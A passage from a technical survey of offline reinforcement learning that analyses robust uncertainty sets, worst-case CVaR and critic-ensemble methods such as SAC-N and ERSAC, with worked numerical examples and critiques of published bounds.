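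The second set uses the χ² distance with a radius proportional to 1/N(s,a). When the cap in its dual formula has no effect, the backup subtracts a penalty of √(radius × variance) from the estimated mean. This penalty is a multiple of √(variance/N), the main term of a Bernstein penalty. For next-state values of 0, 5 and 10, the variance is 11, so a radius of 0.1 gives a penalty of 1.05. With three states, two actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and 120,000 total records, the radius falls to 0.1 after about 9,700 records of the state-action pair.

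With this set, the number of records needed is of order S·C/((1−γ)³ε²), the same rate as the best penalty method. But the theorem applies only to datasets larger than about 1/((1−γ)·S·C·μ²), where μ is the rarest recorded state-action pair's share of the data. For the van with C = 10, this threshold is about 3,300 records if μ is 1%, and 33 million if μ is 0.01%, ignoring constants. A single rarely recorded action can therefore raise the number of records needed before the guarantee applies, as it can for Shi and Chi's robust method.

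Choosing the set with the better rate also means giving up the certified lower bound. If ten records of driving a worn van include no breakdown, the χ² set contains no model in which the van breaks down. Wang, Xiong and Zou accept that the true model may lie outside the set, and prove directly that the resulting policy loses little. An owner who wants a certified lower bound before deployment would have to use the first set, despite its worse rate.

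The experiments used a random problem with 30 states and 20 actions, and a four-by-four grid with holes to avoid. The dataset grew by 40 records at a time, and results were averaged over ten runs. The robust method and the penalty method of Li and colleagues needed similar amounts of data. Value iteration without robustness or a penalty was slower and sometimes settled on a worse policy.

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL*, also replace the penalty with a robust set. Their 2023 preprint proves the S²·C*/((1−γ)⁴ε²) rate for total variation, χ², Kullback–Leibler and Wasserstein distances, and extends the method to linear models. For some linear problems, its suboptimality bound is tighter than that of Jin and colleagues by a factor of √d. In the preprint, Panaganti and colleagues also argue that Wang, Xiong and Zou omitted a factor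 of S by applying an inequality for single numbers to a whole distribution. The published theorem by Wang, Xiong and Zou includes that factor.

Neural versions have no such rates. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, train an ensemble of models and use whichever model gives the lowest backup for each state and action. They keep each new policy close to the previous one and prove that, for a fixed uncertainty set, the exact procedure improves the worst-case value at every round and converges to a robust optimum. The theorem doesn't relate the ensemble to the true environment, so it gives no bound in terms of the number of records. Their method had the highest mean score on four of twelve standard datasets for the simulated robots Hopper and HalfCheetah. These tests used an unchanged simulator, so they are evidence about robust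 sets as a form of pessimism, not about robustness to new dynamics.

An owner who worries about scarce data and the hilly route can cover both with one uncertainty set. With total variation, the radius of that set is the sum of the two separate radii, which gives a rectangular form of the double pessimism of Blanchet and colleagues.

### Worst-case CVaR in one step

Suppose we want the CVaR at level α under the worst model in a set, where the adversary can make any next state up to K times as likely as under the nominal model. CVaR then multiplies the adversary's probabilities by up to 1/α, so the final distribution Q gives no state more than K/α times its nominal probability.

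Every Q within that limit is also possible. The adversary needs a distribution P̃ that lies between αQ and KP for every next state. One exists because αQ never exceeds KP, the αQ add up to α, which is at most 1, and the KP add up to K, which is at least 1. The two layers of caution are therefore exactly equivalent to one:

worst-case CVaR at level α = nominal CVaR at level α/K.

In this example, the next values are 0, 5 and 10, with α = 0.2 and K = 2. The worst fifth of nominal outcomes is half 0 and half 5, so the nominal CVaR is 2.5. The adversary doubles the probability of 0 from 0.1 to 0.2, so the worst fifth is all zeros and CVaR falls to 0. The nominal CVaR at level 0.1 is also 0.

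Adding the lower limit 1/K on the ratio, as in the sets of Bennett and colleagues, makes no difference when α is at most K/(K+1), which is 2/3 for K = 2. The lower limit raised the worst-case mean from 4 to 5.25 by keeping some weight on the good outcomes, but a strongly risk-averse objective already ignores those outcomes.

Other distances don't just change the level. Under total variation with a radius ρ below α, the adversary moves a share ρ of the probability to the worst state in the whole problem. The result is

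[ρ·V_min + (α−ρ)·CVaR at level α−ρ] / α.

With ρ = 0.05, α = 0.2 and V_min = 0, this is 1.25 in the same example. We can still use this value in a backup, but it depends on a state that the nominal model may never reach from the current state.

### From one step to many

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) extends the change of level to multi-step problems. It applies CVaR once, to the total discounted cost, and lets the adversary multiply every transition probability by up to K. Ni and Lai conclude that the worst case is static CVaR at level α/K, and suggest solving it with the value iteration of Chow and colleagues.

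This conclusion doesn't follow. Ni and Lai write the dual of CVaR with a limit of 1/α on the reweighting of each transition probability, which describes nested CVaR, whereas static CVaR limits the product of these reweightings along the whole path. They then combine the 1/α limit with K to get K/α for each transition, but treat the result as static CVaR.

The two fair tosses that lead to 10, 6, 4 or 0 can be used to test the formula. Let α = 1/2 and K = 1.2. The adversary can raise the chance of a bad result from 0.5 to 0.6 at each toss, which makes the return 0 with probability 0.36 and 4 with probability 0.24. The worst half of the distribution then averages 1.12. Ni and Lai's formula uses CVaR at level 0.5/1.2 and gives 1.6, while nested CVaR at that level is 0.

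The formula is too optimistic here because it counts the factor K once, although the adversary uses it at both tosses. The correct value happens to equal static CVaR at level α/K². Over 20 transitions, the corresponding level could be as low as α/K²⁰ = 0.013, compared with the formula's α/K = 0.417. In other problems, the formula can be too pessimistic, since an adversary with a limit at each step can't always use its whole allowance on the worst paths.

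Ni and Lai's version for Kullback–Leibler sets has a problem even in one step. They replace worst-case CVaR with entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), the worst mean within a Kullback–Leibler radius of −log α. When the uncertainty set contains only the nominal model, the result should be ordinary CVaR, but their formula still gives EVaR. For next values of 0, 5 and 10 and α = 0.2, EVaR is 0.84 and CVaR is 2.5. The inequality they use to combine the two limits also fails for small changes in the dynamics, so EVaR isn't always a lower bound on worst-case CVaR.

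They also let K depend on the state and action, and define a new risk measure, NCVaR, for the result. To optimise it, they add the current risk level to the state. Their value equation puts the choice of action outside the adversary's choice of weights, the same order that made the CVaR equation of Chow and colleagues wrong for optimisation. The equation can also pass a risk level above 1 to the next state, where they haven't defined the value function. Their algorithm assumes the nominal probabilities are known, so it doesn't show how much data one would need.

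### Three combined problems

The data requirements of a combined guarantee depend on where the two limits apply. The table uses K = 2, α = 0.2 and a 20-step episode, which has 19 transitions. Its last column gives the largest factor by which the objective's adversary can increase the visits that the dataset must cover.

| Changed dynamics limited | CVaR applied | Equivalent problem | Possible increase in visits |
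|---|---|---|---|
| Over the whole path | To the total return | Static CVaR at level α/K | None |
| At each step | At each step | Nested CVaR at level α/K | (K/α)¹⁹ = 10¹⁹ |
| At each step | To the total return | Worst-case average shortfall, with budgets | K¹⁹ ≈ 524,000 |

A combined guarantee exists if the adversary's changes to the dynamics are limited over the whole path, so that the product of its factors along any path is at most K. The one-step argument then applies with whole trajectories as the outcomes. Worst-case static CVaR is exactly static CVaR at level α/K, which Wang and colleagues' static algorithm already solves from a fixed dataset. The slope in their bound changes from 1/α to K/α, and the ordinary coverage coefficient is enough. For α = 0.2 and K = 2, the bound requires 100 times as many episodes as for the mean, compared with 25 times for CVaR alone.

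The hilly route doesn't fit such a budget. It makes each breakdown of a worn van 5/3 times as likely, so a path on which the van breaks down the first two times it is driven worn becomes 2.8 times as likely. A budget of K = 2 rules this out. Permanent changes affect every step, so they usually need a limit at each step.

When CVaR also applies at each step, the combined backup is nested CVaR at level α/K. This is no harder to compute, but it worsens the coverage problem of nested CVaR. In the earlier two-state example, the agent reached the unknown choice only by staying in the bad state, with probability 0.1 at each transition. Under nested CVaR at α = 0.2, the adversary can raise that probability to 0.5, and the unknown choice affects the value by about two millionths. Under a robust average with K = 2, the adversary can raise the probability only to 0.2, and the effect is even smaller.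 Under both together, the adversary can raise the probability to 1, and the unknown choice determines the entire value. An owner could therefore safely ignore the missing data under either objective alone, but not under the combination.

Ni and Lai set out to solve the third problem. It doesn't reduce to nested CVaR at level α/K, because α applies only once. In the two-state example, the adversary can raise the chance of staying to at most 0.2 at each step, and the unknown choice changes CVaR by far less than a trillionth. Worst-case CVaR of the total return is therefore much less vulnerable to missing data, although a factor of K at every step can still make the coverage requirement grow exponentially with the horizon.

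### What a proof for the third problem would need

There seems to be no published suboptimality bound for this third problem when the dataset covers only part of the state space. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar objective, applying one coherent risk measure to the randomness of the environment and another to uncertainty about the model, but it learns on-policy, from data that the current policy generates. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (2026) notes that most finite-sample results for robust discounted problems without CVaR assume known dynamics or a simulator.

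Existing results suggest the following proof sketch for tabular problems with H steps and known, deterministic rewards between 0 and 1. Nobody has published it as a theorem.

1. **Turn CVaR into an average.** For a target b, the objective is b minus 1/α times the worst-case average shortfall below b. The order of the adversary's choice and the choice of b doesn't matter if the uncertainty sets are convex and the adversary may respond to the whole history. The remaining budget then supplies all the memory that the policy needs.

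2. **Write a robust backup with budgets.** Let U(s,b) be minus the worst-case average shortfall from state s with budget b. Its backup chooses the action with the highest CVaR at level 1/K of U(s′, b−r). The level α doesn't appear in the backup. For the two tosses with K = 1.2 and a target of 4, the worst-case shortfall is 0.36 × 4 = 1.44, and the objective at α = 1/2 is 4 − 2 × 1.44 = 1.12, the correct value.

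3. **Subtract a penalty.** CVaR at level 1/K has slope K, so a Hoeffding penalty of order K·H/√N(s,a) should keep U below its true value. The proof has to make this hold at all budgets at once, and it has to account for rounding the budgets to a grid.

4. **Follow the errors.** The gap between the best and the estimated value builds up step by step as in the earlier proofs, with averages taken under the adversary's probabilities.

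5. **Count the records along that path.** Let C_K be the largest ratio between the best policy's visits under any allowed dynamics and the visits in the dataset. Adding the penalties and multiplying by 1/α gives a suboptimality of order (K/α)·H²·√(S·A·C_K/n) for n episodes, up to logarithms and the rounding error. The number of actions A appears because the best action in a state can depend on the budget.

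For K = 1, the bound reduces to the corrected static CVaR bound, and for α = 1 it reduces to a bound for robust average reward. The factor (K/α)² in the number of episodes may be larger than necessary, as may the factor 1/α² for static CVaR alone. The exponential growth of C_K is harder to avoid without further assumptions about the environment.

The first step also gives the adversary more freedom than the hilly route would have. An adversary that sees the remaining budget can make roads worse for a firm that is already behind its target, whereas a real road is equally steep whatever budget remains. If the dynamics can change only once, the backup still gives a valid lower bound, but it may be too pessimistic. Finding the exact worst case would require linking the adversary's choices across budgets, which breaks the rectangular structure that makes the backup possible.

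## Uncertainty sets over action values

The uncertainty sets of the last two sections contained transition probabilities, and counts of records determined how large they had to be. A neural critic has no such counts, so Chenreddy and Delage build the set from its output, the Q-values of the actions available in a state. When data are scarce, their method, ERSAC (epistemic robust soft actor-critic), beats the ensemble method it generalises. It could also be given a form of distributional robustness with little change. ERSAC has no performance guarantee, because its training does not tie the size of the sets to the size of the critics' errors.

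### The lowest of many critics

ERSAC generalises SAC-N, which An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, derived from soft actor-critic. SAC-N extends the usual backup of the lower of two critics to N critics, and moves all of them towards the same target:

y = r + γ · [ min over i of Qᵢ(s′,a′) − w · log π(a′|s′) ].

Here a′ is an action that the current policy π samples in the next state s′, and w scales the reward for randomness in the policy. Training shifts the policy toward actions whose lowest estimate is high.

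The minimum penalises actions missing from the data because training makes the critics agree on recorded actions, while their estimates differ more on others. If the N estimates were independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest would average about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean for N = 10, 2.5 for N = 100 and 3.0 for N = 500. Using fifty times as many critics therefore only roughly doubles the penalty. On one dataset for the robot Hopper, An and colleagues needed 500 critics for stable training.

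They traced this to the critics' slopes. If all the critics slope the same way around a recorded action, they also give similar values to unrecorded actions in that direction, whether or not those values are correct, and taking the minimum subtracts almost nothing. Their second method, EDAC, adds a term to the loss that penalises similar slopes, and needs about a tenth as many critics. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) lists published scores for nine datasets of simulated walking robots, on which EDAC averages 92.9 and SAC-N 83.5. Most of the difference comes from that Hopper dataset, where EDAC scores 101.7 and SAC-N 40.8.

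### One worst vector for all actions

ERSAC assumes a finite list of actions, so a critic's output in a state is a vector with one Q-value per action. From the critics' vectors it builds a set U(s), and it changes the target to

y = r + γ · [ min over q in U(s′) of Σ π(a′|s′) q(a′) + w · entropy of π in s′ ].

The minimum is now outside the average over actions. The adversary knows the policy's probabilities and picks one vector for all the actions together.

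Suppose three critics estimate the values of two actions as (10, 2), (4, 8) and (7, 5), and the policy takes each action half the time. Every critic then values the policy at 6. SAC-N takes the lowest estimate for each action, 4 and 2, and so values the policy at 3, although no critic gives both of those estimates.

Chenreddy and Delage compare three shapes for the uncertainty set. In the table, μ is the mean of the critics' vectors, π·Q is a critic's value for the policy, and Var is the variance across critics.

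| Set | What it contains | Worst-case value of π | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Every vector between the lowest and highest estimate of each action | Σ π(a) · minᵢ Qᵢ(a) | 3 |
| Convex hull | Every weighted average of the critics' vectors | minᵢ Σ π(a) Qᵢ(a) | 6 |
| Ellipsoid | Every vector within a distance Υ of μ, scaled by the critics' covariance | π·μ − Υ · √Var(π·Q) | 6 |

The formula for the hull holds because a weighted sum is lowest at a corner of the hull, and each corner is one of the critics. For the ellipsoid, the worst vector lowers each action's mean estimate by Υ · Cov(Q(a), π·Q)/√Var(π·Q), so an action loses most if its estimates rise and fall with the policy's value. Υ is the smallest radius that covers a chosen share of the critics. In the example, all the critics agree on the value of the even policy, so the variance is zero and the ellipsoid subtracts nothing.

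Critics with the vectors (10, 8), (4, 2) and (7, 5) would produce the same box and the same value of 3. These critics disagree about whether the state is any good, and the hull and an ellipsoid that covers all three critics also give 3. The box is the same in both cases because it ignores how the estimates for different actions vary together across critics.

SAC-N is equivalent to ERSAC with a box uncertainty set. Because probabilities are never negative, the policy's value is lowest when every action's Q-value is lowest, and a box includes the case where this happens for all actions at once. The worst-case value is therefore the average of the lowest estimates over the policy's actions. ERSAC uses this average in its target, while SAC-N uses the lowest estimate for one action sampled from the policy. The expected squared error against a random target equals the squared error against the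 target's mean plus the target's variance. That variance does not depend on the critics being trained, so both expected losses have the same gradient. The two policy objectives are also the same.

The policy update averages the following gradient over recorded states:

Σ q*(s,a) · ∇π(a|s) + w · ∇(entropy of π in s),

where the sum runs over actions and q* is the worst vector for the current policy. The gradient treats q* as fixed even though it depends on the policy. The envelope theorem allows this, because at the minimum a small change in the policy affects the worst-case value only directly, to first order.

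With the hull, a policy that takes action one 60% of the time has (4, 8) as its worst vector, so the gradient favours action two. At 40%, the worst vector is (10, 2) and the gradient favours action one. Ignoring the entropy term, the policy ends up at an even mix with a worst-case value of 6, whereas always taking action one has a worst case of 4. With the box, the worst vector is always (4, 2), and the policy moves towards action one until it always takes it. The two kinds of rectangular transition sets differ in the same way, with randomising worthwhile when the adversary had to choose jointly for all actions. In the experiments, policies trained with the box did have lower entropy throughout training, and Chenreddy and Delage think they often settled on an action too early.

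### An Epinet in place of the ensemble

Training a hundred critics is expensive. The high cost of naive ensembles also motivates *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which replaces them with a single network. Chenreddy and Delage use an Epinet, a small network attached to a larger base network, from *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). It takes a random vector z as an extra input, and each z yields a complete set of Q-values, as if it were the number of a critic:

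Q(s,a,z) = μ(s,a) + [learned(s,a) + prior(s,a)] · z.

The base network supplies the mean μ. The other two terms are vectors, one from a trainable network and one from a network whose random weights stay fixed so that estimates keep varying with z where there are no data. Because the formula is linear in z and z is normally distributed, the Q-vectors are also normally distributed. Their mean and covariance can be computed directly from the network, so the ellipsoid can be constructed without sampling.

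ERSAC sets the radius of its uncertainty set so that the set contains 90% of the distribution over action values. The radius is 2.1 standard deviations with two actions, 2.8 with four and 5.1 with 18, the full set of joystick moves in Atari games. For a policy that always takes the same action, the penalty equals the full radius, so the same 90% setting makes ERSAC far more pessimistic when there are many actions.

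Training attaches a random direction c to every record and fits Q(s,a,z) to y + σ̄·(c·z) instead of y, so each z is fitted to a slightly different copy of the dataset. If a state-action pair has n records and the network can fit them freely, its fitted values have a spread of about σ̄/√n across z, which shrinks at the same rate as the penalties in the tabular proofs.

The evidence that Epinets measure ignorance well comes from image classification. A network may give each of two labels a 50% chance because the picture is ambiguous or because the network has had too little training. Predicting two independent labels for the same picture distinguishes these cases. The labels will differ half the time if the picture is ambiguous, but they will match if the network only lacks data, even though the correct label is uncertain. On the ImageNet collection of pictures, *Epistemic Neural Networks*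 reports better joint predictions from an Epinet than from 100 separate networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) also found a large advantage in joint predictions when test conditions changed.

Methods that work well in classification may not work well in offline value learning. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) tested three methods that had worked well in classification and need less computation than the separate networks they replace. These methods were competitive on the walking robots but failed for most settings in mazes, where a four-legged robot has to piece together a route from aimless recorded walks. They did not test Epinets, which also share most of their network among the estimates.

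### What ERSAC gained

Chenreddy and Delage generated most of their datasets with behaviour policies that differed in their attitude to risk. They replaced the average in the behaviour policy's backup with an expectile, which weights squared errors by τ for outcomes below the estimate and by 1−τ for outcomes above it. For a worn van whose next state is worth 5 with probability 0.7 and 2 otherwise, the expectile is 4.86 at τ = 0.1 (risk-seeking), 4.1 at τ = 0.5 (the mean) and 2.62 at τ = 0.9 (risk-averse). They then collected the data by running the finished policy, with one action in ten chosen at random.

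Risk sensitivity enters the experiments only through the behaviour policies. The learners all maximise average return, apart from the entropy bonus, and the scores are average returns, so the results don't show whether ERSAC improves bad outcomes. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the dynamics are deterministic, and the expectile of a single possible outcome is that outcome for every τ. The three CartPole behaviour policies scored 86, 100 and 83, and these differences probably reflect training errors more than risk sensitivity.

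The table shows averages over the three values of τ and ten seeds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the reference policy scores 100. RiverSwim is a chain of states in which the agent has to swim against a current to reach a large reward. "10 per state" means ten recorded transitions for every state.

| Task | Dataset | SAC-N (box) | Hull | Ellipsoid, 90% | Epinet ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
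| Machine replacement | 10 per state | 84 | 86 | 90 | – |
| Machine replacement | 100 per state | 97 | 96 | 95 | – |
| RiverSwim | 10 per state | 47 | 58 | 60 | – |
| RiverSwim | 100 per state | 96 | 97 | 98 | – |
| CartPole | 1,000 | 76 | 74 | 79 | 77 |
| CartPole | 10,000 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 69 | 74 | 97 | 97 |
| LunarLander | 10,000 | 93 | 99 | 101 | 102 |
| LunarLander | 100,000 | 98 | 100 | 104 | 106 |

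The hull and the ellipsoid beat the box (SAC-N) by large margins on the smallest datasets for RiverSwim and LunarLander, and mostly by a few points elsewhere. Chenreddy and Delage claim gains of up to 75% when data are scarce, citing their averaged results, but the largest averaged gain in the two tabular problems is 28%, from 47 to 60. A gain near 75% appears only for RiverSwim with the smallest dataset and the risk-seeking behaviour policy, which itself scored −20, worse than random. In that case, the box scored 37, the hull 64 and the ellipsoid 66. With data from the risk-averse policy, they scored 49, 49 and 52.

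It's also unclear whether the shape of the set explains the gains. The hull, like the ellipsoid, accounts for how estimates vary together, yet on the smallest LunarLander dataset it scored 74, close to the box's 69 and far below the ellipsoid's 97. The sets also differ in size, which can affect the score. On the smallest RiverSwim dataset, an ellipsoid that covered all the critics scored 55, while one that covered 90% of them scored 60. A fair test of shape would tune the amount of pessimism separately for each set. Imitation learning would have been a useful comparison, since with 1,000 CartPole transitions no method reached the behaviour policies' average score of 90.

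The Epinet's main advantage is speed. An epoch on LunarLander took 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N and 0.56 for the ensemble ellipsoid.

On five Atari games with standard datasets and three seeds, the Epinet version averaged 64.0. The established methods CQL (conservative Q-learning) and IQL both averaged 63.8, and SAC-N averaged 52.2. Chenreddy and Delage call these scores episodic returns, but a raw Pong score cannot exceed 21, so they must be normalised. The Epinet version did best on Seaquest and Hero, and CQL did best on Breakout and Pong. Given standard deviations of about five points on most games, the Epinet version tied with CQL and IQL overall and clearly outperformed SAC-N.

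### Letting the adversary reweight the critics

Chenreddy and Delage describe where distributional robustness would fit into ERSAC. The adversary would choose a probability distribution F over Q-vectors from an ambiguity set, a set of candidate distributions. The policy's value under F depends only on the mean vector, so

min over F of E_F[π·q] = min over q̄ of π·q̄,

where q̄ ranges over the means of the candidate distributions. Every ambiguity set therefore implies an ordinary set of vectors, and ERSAC can use that set with the same target and the same policy gradient.

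With N critics, the nominal distribution gives each a weight of 1/N. CVaR at level α, for example, lets the adversary raise any weight to at most 1/(αN). The three critics value action one at 10, 4 and 7. At α = 1 the weights stay equal and the action is worth 7. At α = 2/3 the cap is one half, so the adversary puts half the weight on each of the two lowest critics and the action is worth 5.5. At α = 1/3 all the weight goes to the lowest critic and the action is worth 4. The even policy is worth 6 at every level because every critic values it at 6.

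The set of mean vectors is a single point at α = 1 and the full convex hull at α = 1/N, so varying α between these values adjusts the pessimism continuously. The set never becomes the box, because that would require different weights for each action.

ERSAC's ellipsoid is already distributionally robust in a similar sense. If the adversary may choose any weights on the critics within a χ² distance ρ of equal weights, the worst-case value is π·μ − √(ρ · Var(π·Q)), which is the ellipsoid's formula with Υ = √ρ. For action one, ρ = 0.5 gives 7 − √(0.5 × 6) = 5.27. The two worst-case values agree only while no weight has to be negative. Beyond that radius, the ellipsoid also contains vectors that no reweighting of the critics can produce.

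Operations researchers have studied this way of building sets for years. In 2009, Dimitris Bertsimas and David Brown worked out what a given coherent risk measure implies for the uncertainty set in a robust linear problem. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) notes that critics of robust optimisation often call its uncertainty sets arbitrary, and proves that a coherent risk measure can be described equally well by an uncertainty set or by the reweightings it allows. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) explains that CVaR leads to a polytope, a set with flat faces, and that the robust problem becomes a linear programme. In ERSAC, the designer would then choose a risk level instead of a shape, and finding the best action probabilities in one state would also be a linear programme if the entropy term were left out.

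However, reweighting the critics does not protect against changed dynamics, because they are all trained on the same records from the old route. If they all estimate the value of driving a worn van at 4.49, no weights can produce 3.95, its value on the hilly route. Protecting against the new route requires uncertainty sets over transitions.

### Beliefs and outcomes

A CVaR over critics measures risk over beliefs about Q-values, and each Q-value is already an average over outcomes. Suppose an action returns 0 or 10 with equal chance and the dataset contains thousands of records of it. Well-trained critics will all give 5, so every uncertainty set shrinks to that value and CVaR over the critics is 5 for any α, but CVaR over the outcomes at α = 1/2 is 0. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies CVaR to beliefs about whole environments, averaging the expected return over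 the worst fraction α of them. Adding a CVaR over beliefs to ERSAC would not provide the risk-aware objective that Chenreddy and Delage list separately among their future directions.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines caution about lack of data with caution about bad outcomes, mainly for classification. It uses a credal set, a set of plausible label distributions, for the first and CVaR for the second. For each prediction, its rule finds the average amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold under the worst distribution in the credal set, and it picks the prediction for which this amount is lowest. If the set has one member, the criterion is ordinary CVaR, and if CVaR's level is 1, it is the worst-case average loss. The paper treats the two kinds of caution separately, whereas the 1R2R method of Rigter and colleagues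 covers both with one risk measure.

Löhr and colleagues also choose the size of the set in a principled way, by keeping every label distribution whose likelihood, given similar training examples, is at least a chosen fraction of the highest likelihood. This produces a Kullback–Leibler ball with a radius inversely proportional to the number of similar examples. With a fraction of 0.1, the radius is 0.23 for ten examples and 0.023 for a hundred. The method works because every training example has a label.

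### No record contains a Q-value

ERSAC's 90% ellipsoid covers 90% of the critics, or of the Epinet's distribution. If a hundred critics all estimate an action's value at between 4.9 and 5.1 and the true value is 2, the ellipsoid still covers 90% of the critics but misses the true value. Chenreddy and Delage model their approach on robust optimisation with side information, which calibrates its sets against observed outcomes so that they contain the next one with a stated probability. Offline learning cannot calibrate its sets this way because the dataset contains rewards and next states, but no true Q-values of the policy being trained.

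Upadhyay's method, UNIQ, calibrates against one-step errors instead. It sets aside part of the dataset, computes |r + γV(s′) − V(s)| for each record in that part, and divides the ensemble's standard deviation by a high quantile of the results. In a one-seed test on Hopper, removing this rescaling lowered the score from 59.3 to 16.1. Upadhyay describes the quantile as a scale factor for the whole task, not as a guarantee for each state.

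One-step errors don't reliably measure errors in value. With γ = 0.99, raising every value by 50 changes each one-step error by at most 0.5. One-step errors also include the environment's randomness. For the worn van, the backup averages 4.49, but a single record gives 5.3 or 2.6, so the errors are 0.81 or 1.89 even if the values are exactly right.

ERSAC's loss adds to the problem by moving every critic towards the same target. Chenreddy and Delage note in a footnote that the loss is lowest when the distribution of Q-vectors collapses to a single point. Every uncertainty set is then a single point too, and the pessimism disappears. With tabular critics, all of them would eventually agree about any recorded state-action pair, however many records it had. If the only record of an action was lucky, they would all overestimate its value. Chenreddy and Delage suggest preventing the collapse with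 early stopping, a penalty on low entropy or a fixed prior. How much the critics disagree then depends on these choices as well as on the data.

The common target causes another problem, which Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed for very wide networks with the penalty "mean minus one standard deviation". Lowering the target for one recorded pair also changes the network's estimates for other pairs, and may raise them. Suppose the critics' disagreement about a pair gives a penalty of 1, but the pair also receives −1/2 times a penalty of 4 from another pair. The total is 1 − 2 = −1, so the penalty becomes a bonus. If each critic instead follows its own targets and the method measures disagreement only at the end, the combined penalty is a standard deviation, which can't be negative. In this example it is √(1² + (−2)²) ≈ 2.2 if the errors are independent.

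In 221 of 1,000 simulations with random data and linear critics, the shared target turned the penalty into a bonus for at least one state-action pair. The effect seems to matter in practice. Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, with 64 separately trained critics, scored 73 and 71 on two large mazes, compared with 40 and 48 for IQL. The versions with shared targets failed completely in the mazes, including one that took the minimum over its critics, as SAC-N does.

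### When the worst case is a valid lower bound

Let V̂(s) be the worst-case value of the learned policy in state s, leaving out the entropy term. It is a valid lower bound if, in every state,

V̂(s) ≤ Σ π(a|s) · ( r(s,a) + γ E[V̂(s′)] ),

where E is the average under the true dynamics. In words, each set has to contain a vector that is low enough to allow for the error of one backup. The penalties of pessimistic value iteration satisfied the same condition, and the same step-by-step argument shows that V̂ never exceeds the policy's true value. A simpler sufficient condition is that the set in the starting state contains the learned policy's true Q-vector. Because the policy depends on the same data as the sets, a proof has to establish either condition for every policy that training could produce. A suboptimality bound also requires that the sets be narrow enough wherever a good policy goes.

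Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, meet both requirements with a set of whole Q-functions. For each policy, they keep the functions whose average squared one-step error exceeds the smallest achievable one by no more than a threshold. Comparing with the smallest achievable error removes the environment's randomness, which for the worn van would add 1.53 to the squared error of even a perfect function. They score each policy by the lowest starting value among the remaining functions and return the policy with the highest score. If the class of functions contains every candidate policy's Q-function and is closed under backups, a threshold of

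139 · V_max² · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n

keeps the true Q-function in the set with probability 1−δ. Here V_max is the largest possible value, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of functions and policies, and n is the number of records. The loss relative to any well-covered policy then shrinks as 1/√n. With V_max = 10, a million functions, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 120,000 records, the threshold is about 3.5, which still allows a typical error of almost 2 in every backup.

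Searching over all policies and functions is impractical, but Xie and colleagues also give a practical version with a slightly weaker guarantee. Their adversary must use one function for the whole problem, whereas ERSAC's adversary chooses separately in each state and can combine the worst states of different critics.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2023), in *VIPeR*, prove a bound for a method much closer to SAC-N. Working backwards from the last step, they train M networks on the target r + V̂(s′) plus random noise, drawn separately for each network and record, and take the minimum for each action. All the networks use the same pessimistic V̂, so a shared target doesn't by itself rule out a guarantee. The noise keeps the networks from collapsing to a point, and the proof requires it to be large enough to cover the error of each backup. The suboptimality is at most of order

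C* · H^(5/2) · d̃ / √K,

where K is the number of episodes and d̃ measures how many independent directions the data occupy, as the network represents them. The theorem needs two-layer networks whose width is a high-order polynomial in quantities such as the number of episodes, and separate episodes for each step. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's neural experiments used networks 64 units wide without splitting the data, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

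The required noise is also very large. With H = 20, d̃ = 10, 1,000 episodes for each step and δ = 0.05, its standard deviation is at least 195, on a problem whose total return cannot exceed 20. Even a pair with 10,000 records would have a spread of about 2. The Epinet version of ERSAC also uses a common target with noise attached to each record, but its noise scale σ̄ has to be tuned because no theorem establishes how large it should be.

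The proof for VIPeR applies to the box, and smaller sets are harder to justify. Suppose there are three critics and two actions, and the critics' vectors are scattered independently and symmetrically around the true one. Each action's lowest estimate would then be below its true value with probability 7/8. If the errors for the two actions were also independent, the box would give a valid lower bound for every policy about 77% of the time. By a 1962 theorem of J. G. Wendel, the hull would contain the true vector only 25% of the time. With 18 actions, the hull would need 36 critics to contain it 50% of the time.

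## Regret and generalisation when the model is uncertain

An uncertainty set treats each candidate environment as either possible or impossible, while a Bayesian learner gives each one a probability. The learner starts with prior probabilities and uses Bayes' rule to update them with the dataset, which gives the posterior. The extra information allows a less cautious policy, but any guarantee then depends on the prior being reasonable or on the data correcting it.

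### Regret in one environment and regret on average

Suppose the van's owner has two candidate models based on the records, the first with posterior probability 0.7 and the second with 0.3. Driving a worn van is worth 9 under the first model and 1 under the second. Taking it to the garage is worth 6 under both. Driving has the higher average value, 6.6 against 6.

True regret, called suboptimality in the earlier sections, is the difference in value between the best policy and the learned one in the real environment. If the owner drives, the true regret is either 0 or 5, and the owner can't tell which. Bayesian regret averages this difference over the posterior, which gives 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for driving and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the garage. The policy with the highest average value always has the lowest Bayesian regret, because the average value of the best choice under each model (here 8.1) doesn't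 depend on what the owner does.

A worst-case bound must hold in every environment of a class, however improbable. The largest possible regret is 5 for driving and 3 for the garage, so an owner who wanted to minimise the largest regret would choose the garage. The theorems on pessimism fix the environment and hold for all but a fraction δ of the datasets it might produce, whereas Bayesian regret fixes the dataset and averages over the environments that might have produced it. If the prior is bad, this average gives too much weight to the wrong environments.

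### Posterior information loss

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bound the true regret of the policy that maximises average return over the posterior. They measure the learner's remaining ignorance by the posterior information loss (PIL). For a policy π it is

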